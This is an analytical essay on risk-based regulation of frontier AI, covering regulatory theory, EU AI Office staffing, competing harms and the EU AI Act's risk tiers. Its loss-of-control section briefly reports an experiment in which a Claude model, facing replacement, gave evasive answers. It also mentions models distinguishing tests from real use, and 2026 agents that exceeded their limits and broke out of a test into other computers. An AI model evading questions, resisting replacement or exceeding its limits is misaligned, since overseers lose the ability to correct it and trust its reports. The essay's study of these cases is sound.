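# Risk-based regulation of frontier AI: which risks should get scarce regulatory attention

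## What does it mean to regulate by risk, and how much attention do AI regulators have to give?

Under risk-based regulation, a regulator sets its priorities by the likelihood and severity of harm to its objectives, rather than enforcing every rule equally. For example, a food agency might inspect abattoirs more often than sweet shops. The practice developed in environmental protection, food hygiene, workplace safety and finance, and laws on artificial intelligence now use its vocabulary. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a category of "high-risk" AI systems, as well as rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The strictest of the rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

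Frontier AI refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The public bodies that oversee these companies are new and small. They cannot examine every model for every danger, and risk-based regulation is a method for choosing what to examine. It is less clear whether the method suits frontier AI, because regulators developed it by overseeing large numbers of farms, kitchens and banks, many of which resemble one another and have problems often enough to leave a record.

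### Risk and uncertainty

Risk is usually defined as likelihood times severity. Multiplying the probability that a harmful event happens within a year by the harm it would do gives the average harm to expect per year. Suppose a worn fairground ride has a 1-in-10 chance each year of injuring 20 people, and a chemical store has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would injure 50,000. The ride's risk is 0.1 × 20 = 2 expected injuries per year, and the store's is 0.0001 × 50,000 = 5. By this measure the store comes first, even though an inspector who watched it for forty years would have only about a 0.4% chance of seeing it explode.

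The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of p. For fairground rides, a regulator may have decades of accident reports. For a kind of explosion that has never happened, engineers might estimate the probability from the failure rates of valves and tanks, but the estimate could be wrong by a large factor. For some dangers, no method yields a trustworthy probability, and these are matters of uncertainty rather than risk. The legal scholars Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, observed that regulators use the language of risk throughout, although some have plentiful incident data, some deal with events too rare for reliable calculation, and some deal with matters that can't be assigned probabilities at all.

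AI regulators have to deal with both conditions. The European Commission's list of systemic risks, as reported in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), includes cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving pathogens, toxic chemicals or nuclear and radioactive material. Reports of AI-assisted break-ins can accumulate until they provide a rough statistic, but nobody has a series of past events from which to compute the yearly odds that a model helps someone release a pathogen. An official can still score both dangers out of five, and the scores won't show this difference in evidence. Black and Baldwin warn that a number can hide the hesitations and qualifications of the person who chose it, and that outsiders then mistake the whole system for a quantitative one.

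### From the Hampton Review to a general method

British regulators were early users of the method. In 2005 the Hampton Review, a UK government review of inspection and enforcement, recommended that every regulator adopt a risk-based framework. It endorsed those that the Environment Agency, the Food Standards Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Financial Services Authority had already developed. The review's title, *Reducing Administrative Burdens*, suggests part of the appeal, which is that a regulator that concentrates on dangerous firms can leave the others alone. The government then used a 2007 code of practice to put UK regulators under a statutory duty to organise their data collection, inspections, advice and sanctions by risk.

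Other countries copied and combined the models. Australia's prudential regulator drew on the Canadian and British ones, and Dutch and Indonesian supervisors adapted the Australian version. By 2016, the OECD had also taken up the idea, and some regulators had extended it from scheduling inspections to setting policy (Baldwin and Black, 2016, *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*).

The argument for risk-based regulation starts with the fact that regulators have more rules than they can enforce in every firm at all times. They have therefore always been selective, often without admitting it. Under a risk-based framework, they make their choices explicit and give reasons for them. Black and Baldwin find five elements common to the frameworks they studied.

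The regulator starts with its objectives, because a risk is always a risk to something. An office responsible for protecting fundamental rights and one responsible for preventing mass casualties could rank different dangers highest for the same AI model.

The regulator then sets its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept. Black and Baldwin call this extremely challenging and think politics often decides the level. A regulator may judge a certain rate of failure acceptable and find, after a failure, that ministers, newspapers and the public disagree. Black and Baldwin call this "political risk" and regard it as a critical part of any risk-based system.

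The regulator then assesses two kinds of risk. Inherent risk is the danger in the activity itself, and control risk is the danger that the firm's management and safeguards fail to contain it. The firm's compliance record is evidence of control risk. Some regulators assess risk numerically, and environmental regulators in England and Ireland often have firms calculate their own figures. Others, in food safety and finance, rely mainly on the judgement of experienced officials, which allows more flexibility but depends heavily on having such officials.

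Regulators then turn the assessment into a score or a rank. Many use three bands, like traffic lights, while the UK Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories. Most scores describe risk at a single point in time, but Canada's banking supervisor required its staff to record which way they expected a firm's risk to move and how soon.

Last, the regulator directs more of its inspectors' hours and enforcement effort to where the scores are high. Allocating resources this way is a main reason for having a framework, though Black and Baldwin report that in practice regulators do not always do this.

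How inherent and control risk combine makes more difference than it may seem to. Suppose that a regulator scores inherent risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies by a factor for management, below 1 for good and above 1 for bad. A chlorine works scores 5, but its managers are excellent, so the factor is 0.5 and the result is 2.5. A paint factory scores 3, with broken alarms and two past violations, so the factor is 1.2 and the result is 3.6. The inspectors go to the paint factory. Now suppose that the regulator does not trust good management to offset more than a fifth of the inherent danger. The chlorine works comes out at 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the inspectors go there instead. Nothing about either plant has changed. (The numbers are invented, but Black and Baldwin confirm that real regulators combine the two halves in different ways.)

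In their later article, Baldwin and Black mainly argue that such choices are present throughout risk-based regulation. They hold that a risk is a cluster of causes and effects that somebody has put together for a purpose, rather than a single object to be measured, and that different people will put it together differently. They group the influences on a regulator's priorities into three kinds: its theories about the world, its operational limits (above all its resources), and its need to keep its reputation with politicians and the public. These influences can conflict. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency first classed the risks from septic tanks on operational grounds, but considerations of political accountability overrode that classification in 2012–13.

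Theory can do more damage to risk-based regulation than politics. Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, the prevailing view in financial economics was that supervisors could keep the system safe by keeping each bank safe. Supervisors did not score the risk from connections between banks because nobody had framed it as a risk. The UK's risk-based financial supervision lost much of its reputation in the crisis, and scoring individual banks more carefully would not obviously have helped.

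Baldwin and Black do not conclude that regulators should abandon risk-based regulation, and a regulator short of staff probably could not manage without some version of it. One alternative they discuss is Malcolm Sparrow's "problem-centred" regulation, in which officials pick important problems and fix them with whatever tools suit, but this also requires them to choose which problems matter most. The literature does undercut the hope, which Black and Baldwin find in the Hampton Review, that risk analysis could settle priorities more or less mechanically. An explicit framework is useful because others can see the value judgements in it and object to them.

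### Three practices under one name

In AI policy, "risk-based" refers to three different practices, and it is easy to defend one with arguments for another.

A legislature can write risk tiers into law as categories that fix which duties apply to a system, model or company. These tiers bind the regulator as well as the firm. For example, the AI Act lists software for recruitment or credit scoring as high-risk, however harmless a given product may be. The duties for that list will apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Whether legal tiers suit general-purpose AI, which has no single use to classify, is discussed later.

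A regulator can also choose whom and what to examine under the law it has. This is risk-based regulation in the sense used by Hampton and by Black and Baldwin. A regulator would need to make this choice even under a law with no tiers, and tiers do not remove the need, because the top tier may contain more firms than the regulator can examine closely. Four later questions concern this choice: which harms should come first, which developers to single out, whether anyone can rank them by risk, and how a small office should divide its time.

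Finally, the law can require firms to manage their own risks. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, and officials check their work. This shifts much of the work from the regulator to companies that know their models better than any outsider does. It also means that the regulator relies partly on information from those companies when deciding which of them to prioritise. Both the companies and the regulator must decide how much risk is tolerable and how to weigh a catastrophe of small or unknown probability.

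### How many people there are

The need to choose among risks is most acute at the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had powers that *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary), and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

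Published counts of the European AI Office's staff disagree, mostly because they count different things. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official at the end of July who gave a total of 145 people in six teams. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed "more than 125" in May. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The higher figures are probably the current ones. They roughly match the staffing the Commission had promised for the Office's first day, which the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* reported in May 2024. A year after the launch, an EU portal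 still described a team of more than 100 experts.

Most of these people do not supervise frontier developers. Four of the six units promote AI or coordinate policy, in areas such as robotics, health and "societal good". The other two are the regulation and compliance unit, with 34 staff in Soares' figures, and the AI safety unit, with 38, for a total of 72. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts that total at 71. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gives 36 staff for the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, while Virkkunen's reply gives over 40.

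Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is about the size of either unit alone, so it is too low if both units count as enforcement. Both probably should, since one handles investigations and sanctions and the other tests models. Still, 72 is an upper limit on the number of enforcement staff, because the Office also writes guidelines, draws up codes of practice and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently.

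The work has grown faster than the staff. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 gave the Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the two units divided their staff evenly among just 30 of those companies, each company would get a little over two people, and nobody would be left for the frontier developers. In November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU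 AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Office has limited outside help. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency assists the Office's parent department in the Commission. Christoph notes that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess a frontier model. Staff can also do little without access to the models, and The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some, including Anthropic's Mythos.

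Soares reports that the Commission proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU budget for 2027. AP made the expansion sound more immediate when it wrote at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people. Politis also reports that about 40 positions will open across the two units during 2027. The two units therefore very likely still have around 70 people in December 2026, and full recruitment would bring them to about 110.

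Recruitment has been slow before. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico.

Even 110 falls well short of what critics want. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. That figure covers only supervisors, so the fair comparison is with the 72, not the Office's present total of 145. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued for at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units. In May 2026 he and four colleagues from other political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. None of these critics is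 a neutral judge of how large the Office should be, and neither target comes with a public calculation of hours per model. In October the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Comparisons with other countries are rough. Transformer, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, put the UK AI Security Institute's starting funds at £100 million, against €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office, and found that at least two people had left the Office for the Institute in 2025. These are starting sums rather than yearly budgets, so they are a weak guide to funding in 2026. The Institute is also a government body for research and testing rather than a regulator, while the AI Office has the power to compel and to fine. No comparable figures for supervisory staff or budget seem to be public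 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, or for the offices that administer the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

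## Which harms from AI compete for a regulator's attention?

An office with about 70 people to test models and enforce the law has at least eight kinds of harm to choose from: fraud and sexual deepfakes, discrimination in automated decisions, harm to chatbot users, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and slow damage to institutions. These harms differ in how bad they would be and how well they are understood. Some already have victims. For others, researchers have measured what models can do in tests, but it is uncertain how well the results predict what would happen outside them. The case for worrying about loss of control and damage to institutions rests mostly on argument.

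*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a broad recent survey of this evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers research published before December 2025, a cutoff that matters most for cyberattacks, where there have been developments since. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition limits itself to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and leaves the rest to bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel, so a regulator that took its list of harms from the report would leave out discrimination.

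### Harms that already have victims

Criminals use AI to clone a voice or face and pose as a relative in trouble or a company director. Documented losses range from small sums sent by families to transfers of millions authorised by executives. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

Sexual deepfakes put a real person's likeness into sexual images or videos without consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates. Better detection would leave much of this harm in place, because telling viewers that an image is fake does little for the person in it.

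Nobody has good figures for the total. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents shows a steep rise since 2021 in reported events involving generated content, but the count can rise because people report more. It can also miss many cases, since fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

Discrimination in automated decisions is also a recorded harm. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on a published taxonomy of three kinds of harm: unfair allocation of resources, worse performance for some groups, and outputs that demean them. Its examples include speech recognition that fails on some ways of speaking and an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. These examples illustrate the kinds of harm that occur but don't measure how often they occur. Many of the systems are narrower than frontier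 models, so a frontier regulator encounters the problem mainly when a firm builds another developer's general-purpose model into a product such as recruitment software.

The evidence on harm from chatbots consists of case reports and early research. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of users show more loneliness and less social contact. Some chatbot users have developed delusions or strong emotional dependence, and some have killed themselves after long exchanges with a chatbot. Investigations of those deaths were still under way when their report came out. Cause is hard to establish because lonely or ill people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot in the first place. But even a rare harm is important because so many people use chatbots. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in 2025,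 so a harm that affected one in 100,000 of them would affect 7,000 people.

### Manipulation and cyberattack

Manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. Researchers usually measure AI persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read a text or talk to a chatbot. In the largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, with 76,977 participants, conversations about policy issues moved opinion by about 12 percentage points. In another, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda moved agreement by 21 points and real covert propaganda moved it by 23. Persuasiveness also grew by roughly 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

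There is much less evidence of manipulation on this scale outside experiments. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. One likely reason is that propagandists have to find an audience, which experiments provide, and reaching people often costs more than writing the text. The companies also have an interest in what their investigations find.

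Cyberattacks are better documented, but AI's contribution to them is harder to isolate. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. One security firm also counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than in the previous year. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless judge that AI's contribution to the rise in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other factors.

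They also found no report of an AI system carrying out a whole attack in the real world without human help. That finding is out of date, because developers' own agents broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 (discussed later). AI's ability to find software flaws also helps defenders repair them, so a regulator that restricts it too broadly could leave software less safe.

### Biological and chemical weapons

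The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests. One study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts it was compared with at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they lacked definitive evidence of dangerous capability but could not rule it out.

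*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out protocols in a physical laboratory, rather than just answer questions about them. Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

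The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

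Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. The trial was also too small. It was planned around expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but at the internet group's actual success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is weak evidence that AI gives novices no help, and better evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not help them enormously. We cannot determine from it what the more capable models of late 2026 would do.

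The result was different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. The contrast with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that current models convey written knowledge better than manual skill. Participants in both arms of that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

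Tests of frontier models only partly cover chemical weapons, which have received less evaluation than biological ones, and specialised biological design tools, many of which come from developers outside the frontier companies. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

### Loss of control and slow damage

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The supporting evidence comes from experiments on parts of the problem. In one, researchers instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages implying that it would be replaced. It gave evasive answers about what it had done.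 The result is less alarming because the model was roughly following its instructions. A more practical concern is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. In the incidents of 2026, agents were also recorded exceeding their limits, though the developers could still shut them down.

Slow damage is the hardest of the eight harms to observe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" existential risk, a sudden catastrophe caused by an advanced system, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Some of these disruptions are visible. Deepfakes may make courts less able to rely on recordings, and manipulative content could erode trust in sources of information. Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that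 reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. The claim that such effects add up to a collapse is still a theoretical argument, and no test of a single model could confirm it.

### Criteria for ranking harms

Besides likelihood and severity, a regulator might ask whether the damage can be undone, how many people it affects, who those people are, and whether another authority already deals with it. These criteria are all reasonable, but together they don't produce a single ranking of harms.

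Suppose, using invented numbers, that sexual deepfakes harm 200,000 people a year in the regulator's territory, and that AI adds a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that would kill one million. The epidemic's expected toll is 1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 200 deaths a year. If the regulator ranks harms by the number of people affected in an average year, deepfakes come first by a thousand to one. If it also considers severity, it must decide how many cases of deepfake abuse are as bad as one death. The epidemic comes first if that number is above 1,000, and deepfakes come first if it is below. Choosing the number is a moral judgement that more laboratory trials can't settle. Trials could change the estimated probability of the epidemic, and at 1 in 500 the order would switch at 100 cases per death.

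Regulators in other fields routinely make such judgements. Baldwin and Black note that probability and impact count equally in a "pure" model, but in practice agencies often treat harm to large numbers of people as high-risk even when it is improbable. Some agencies also give weight to who the victims are. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales prioritises risks to people seeking asylum advice, whom it considers more vulnerable than people seeking advice on commercial contracts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tolerates larger losses among professional customers than among ordinary consumers. Giving weight to victims' vulnerability would move sexual deepfakes and harm to isolated chatbot users up an AI regulator's list.

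They could move down again if the regulator considers what other authorities already cover. Police already pursue fraud, and equality and data-protection bodies can act on some discrimination, whereas few organisations have the access or skill to test a frontier model for help with pathogens. But a regulator can easily overestimate what others are doing. The Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded in 2005 after years of oversight by two regulators. The Health and Safety Executive had given the site a higher priority than the Environment Agency had, because their mandates differed. The official investigation found that nobody in the planning or regulatory system had considered the danger to people living nearby, since it fell within nobody's mandate. An AI regulator that leaves a harm to another authority should therefore check that the authority has the powers and staff to deal with it.

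Fry objects to categorising harms by risk at all. She argues that calling something a "risk" assumes a view of what is undesirable and for whom, while making that judgement look technical. The people who draw up the categories may never have encountered the harms that fall on marginalised groups, so those harms end up in a low category or in none. She adds that some dangers from frontier models are "unknown unknowns", to which it makes little sense to assign probabilities.

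Her first point is sound, but it isn't a reason for a regulator to stop ranking harms, since an unstated ranking is harder to challenge. A regulator would do better to publish the weights, record who bears each harm, and let affected groups contest both. Her second point applies to some risks more than others. Nobody can calculate the odds of losing control of a future system, but the interval from Hong and colleagues narrows one uncertain quantity. Her paper, apparently student work, makes a conceptual argument and offers no evidence on how often AI risk frameworks overlook particular groups.

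### Present harms or catastrophic harms first

People who would put present harms first can point to the quality of the evidence, since the victims are identifiable and a regulator can find out within a year or two whether its action helped. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics add that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the harm their products already do.

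Another argument concerns fairness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries name extinction as the most important risk. It points to disinformation in Kenya that predates large language models, and argues that the immediate consequences of such disruption would be much more significant in the global South. It argues that the usual list of present harms also fails to capture what AI does to poorer countries.

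The case for putting catastrophic harms first starts with the fact that some cannot be reversed. Courts, police and consumer agencies can improve as they respond to repeated frauds, but they cannot learn from a catastrophe that leaves no chance to recover. *Big bang, low bar* argues, in reply to the *Nature* editorial, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, a specialist office should use its unusual powers on dangers that ordinary agencies cannot examine. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of whether to wait for recorded harm an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that don't work, while late action may leave society exposed.

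In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. That estimate doesn't settle whether a regulator should put extinction ahead of fraud or discrimination. A practical weakness of putting catastrophe first is that, if no disaster occurs, the regulator can't easily tell whether its work prevented one or there was never much danger.

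Others think the conflict is overstated. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues this, and the technology partly supports it. The ability to generate persuasive text is useful to fraudsters and propagandists, and might one day help a system evade oversight. Rules that give officials access to models, or require firms to report incidents, are useful against several harms at once. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk goes further, because it includes today's smaller harms in the route to a catastrophe.

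In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the worry about distraction through three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. All groups then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

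Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated these harms as more likely than existential ones in every condition. In the second experiment, the existential headlines did lower the perceived impact of immediate risks, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale (adjusted P = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so the earlier result may well have been chance.

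The study is good evidence of survey participants' immediate reactions, but it can't show what happens to an agency's budget. A respondent can rate both kinds of risk at nine out of ten, but an official who spends a month on a virology test can't spend the same month on chatbot complaints. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas legislators and officials hear the same arguments for years, including from lobbyists. In a University of Zurich news item, Gilardi argued that public discourse shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for public debate, but an agency planning its staffing still faces some conflict between the two kinds of risk. The conflict is smaller when more of the work addresses several harms at once.

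### What regulators in fact pick

Formal criteria only partly explain a regulator's priorities. The three influences that Baldwin and Black identify (ways of thinking, operational limits, and political or reputational pressure) help predict where an AI regulator's priorities might drift.

Organisations tend to manage what their methods can measure. AI researchers have built many tests of hacking skill and biological knowledge, so a unit staffed by model evaluators can readily measure those dangers, but there is no comparable test for declining trust in courts. Even competent and conscientious officials could therefore miss slow damage to institutions, as regulators missed the connections between banks before the financial crisis.

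Operational limits usually push regulators towards harms that are frequent and close at hand. Inquiries into mining and chemical disasters found that safety inspectors had concentrated on slips and trips rather than on explosions. Before the Royal Bank of Scotland failed in 2008, the UK's financial regulator was busy with the mis-selling of retail products and the aftermath of an insurer's collapse, and gave little time to bank failures that it considered improbable. Legal powers also affect which risks get attention. US officials knew before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 that new offshore drilling methods carried serious environmental risks, but they had no rules for those methods and did not treat the risks as something to act on. An official at the EU's AI Office can pursue a missing summary of training data as a definite breach, but has no comparable case to pursue when the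 chance of an epidemic rises slightly.

Political pressure often works in the same direction. Ireland's environmental regulator made odour a priority because so many people complained about it, and the Dutch regulator scored "social impacts" separately to capture whatever was prominent in politics and the media. The public's main worries about AI also concern everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. Some of them work for campaigning organisations and so have a stake in which messages succeed, but their finding fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected.

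The experience of older regulators suggests that frequent harms are more likely to crowd out rare catastrophes than the reverse. An AI office could be an exception if it mainly hires people who test models for catastrophic capabilities, or if its statute directs it to systemic risks. It would then be more likely to neglect discrimination and harm to chatbot users.

Scotland's environmental regulator tried to choose its priorities more deliberately. In 2009–10 a group of senior staff picked about half a dozen problems for special attention. The following year, to avoid favouring the "pet projects of the loudest shouters", they consulted managers across the agency and drew up a list of ten issues. They asked officials to justify each one before settling on six or seven. Even then, senior staff spread the projects across departments so that no group would seem favoured.

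## Do risk tiers suit general-purpose AI?

An agency can revise its priorities every year, but a legislature's risk tiers stay fixed until someone amends the law. Most of the tiers in the EU's AI Act sort AI by use, which works reasonably well for software with one purpose. A general-purpose model has many uses, so lawmakers put the most capable models in a separate tier that isn't based on use.

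### The tiers by use

The Act defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but nobody has to estimate either to find a product's tier. Legislators assigned practices and uses to tiers, and a company looks up its product in the lists. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording.

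Article 5 prohibits some practices outright. Companies may not sell AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability, and nobody may use AI to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500.

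A system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first covers AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and existing EU law must require an outside body to check that product. The second is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

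Transparency duties apply to AI that people might mistake for a human, or whose output they might mistake for real. Chatbot makers must ensure that users are told they are talking to a machine, makers of generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. Commentators usually call everything else minimal risk. Makers of spam filters and video-game opponents have almost no duties under the Act beyond helping their staff understand AI.

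A product can fall into more than one risk tier. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is subject to both the high-risk rules and the rule that people must be told they are dealing with a machine. The tiers are often drawn as a pyramid with each product on one level, which is misleading.

### Classifying one product

Suppose a company in Texas sells a program to employers in France. The program reads job applications, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter a ranked list.

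The Act applies to the company, even though it is outside the EU, because it covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market. Article 5 doesn't ban scoring applications, but it would ban adding a feature that inferred employees' emotions from webcam video, unless the feature had a medical or safety purpose. The product route to high-risk status doesn't apply, since the program isn't part of a product such as a lift or a medical device. Annex III does apply, because it expressly covers AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

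The company could still look for an exemption, because the Act excludes Annex III systems from the tier if they pose no significant risk of harm. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A program that only converted applications to a common format might be exempt. The ranking program isn't, because the exemption never covers profiling, which EU data-protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work.

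The program is therefore high-risk. The company must manage its risks, check the training data for quality and bias, write technical documentation and assess whether the program complies with the Act. For employment software, this assessment involves no outside body. The company then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database.

Much of this classification depends on the program's "intended purpose", which the Act bases on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor of recruitment software can hardly describe its product in these documents without stating its purpose.

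### Why a general-purpose model does not fit

Suppose, instead of buying a recruitment tool, the recruiter pastes 200 applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The applicants face much the same risk of unfair rejection, but the chatbot's maker never offered it for recruitment and may even forbid that use. If the law classified the chatbot by everything people could do with it, it and every rival would be high-risk in most of the eight areas, but it might be high-risk in none if the law considered only the maker's stated purpose.

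The Act partly solves this through Article 25, under which someone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. Here, the new provider could be the recruiter's employer, who didn't train the model and can't examine its training data. Makers of general-purpose models must give information about the models' capabilities and limitations to firms that build them into products. This helps a recruitment software company more than a recruiter who uses a chatbot directly.

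A model's capabilities also change after release. Its maker can train it further, and if the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, anyone with the skill can do the same. Users can connect it to tools. A model that could only describe how to log in to a server may be able to log in itself once somebody gives it a command line. The Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or purpose. This rule suits a medical device whose maker controls each version, but the maker and users of a general-purpose model may not know whether a change was substantial until somebody tests the result.

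Finally, AI can cause harm before it is released. The Act is largely a product-safety law, and it excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a supposedly sealed test and into another company's computers, as happened in 2026, fits that definition badly. A thief who steals a model's weights before release could also do harm that no later product check would prevent.

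### The tier for models with systemic risk

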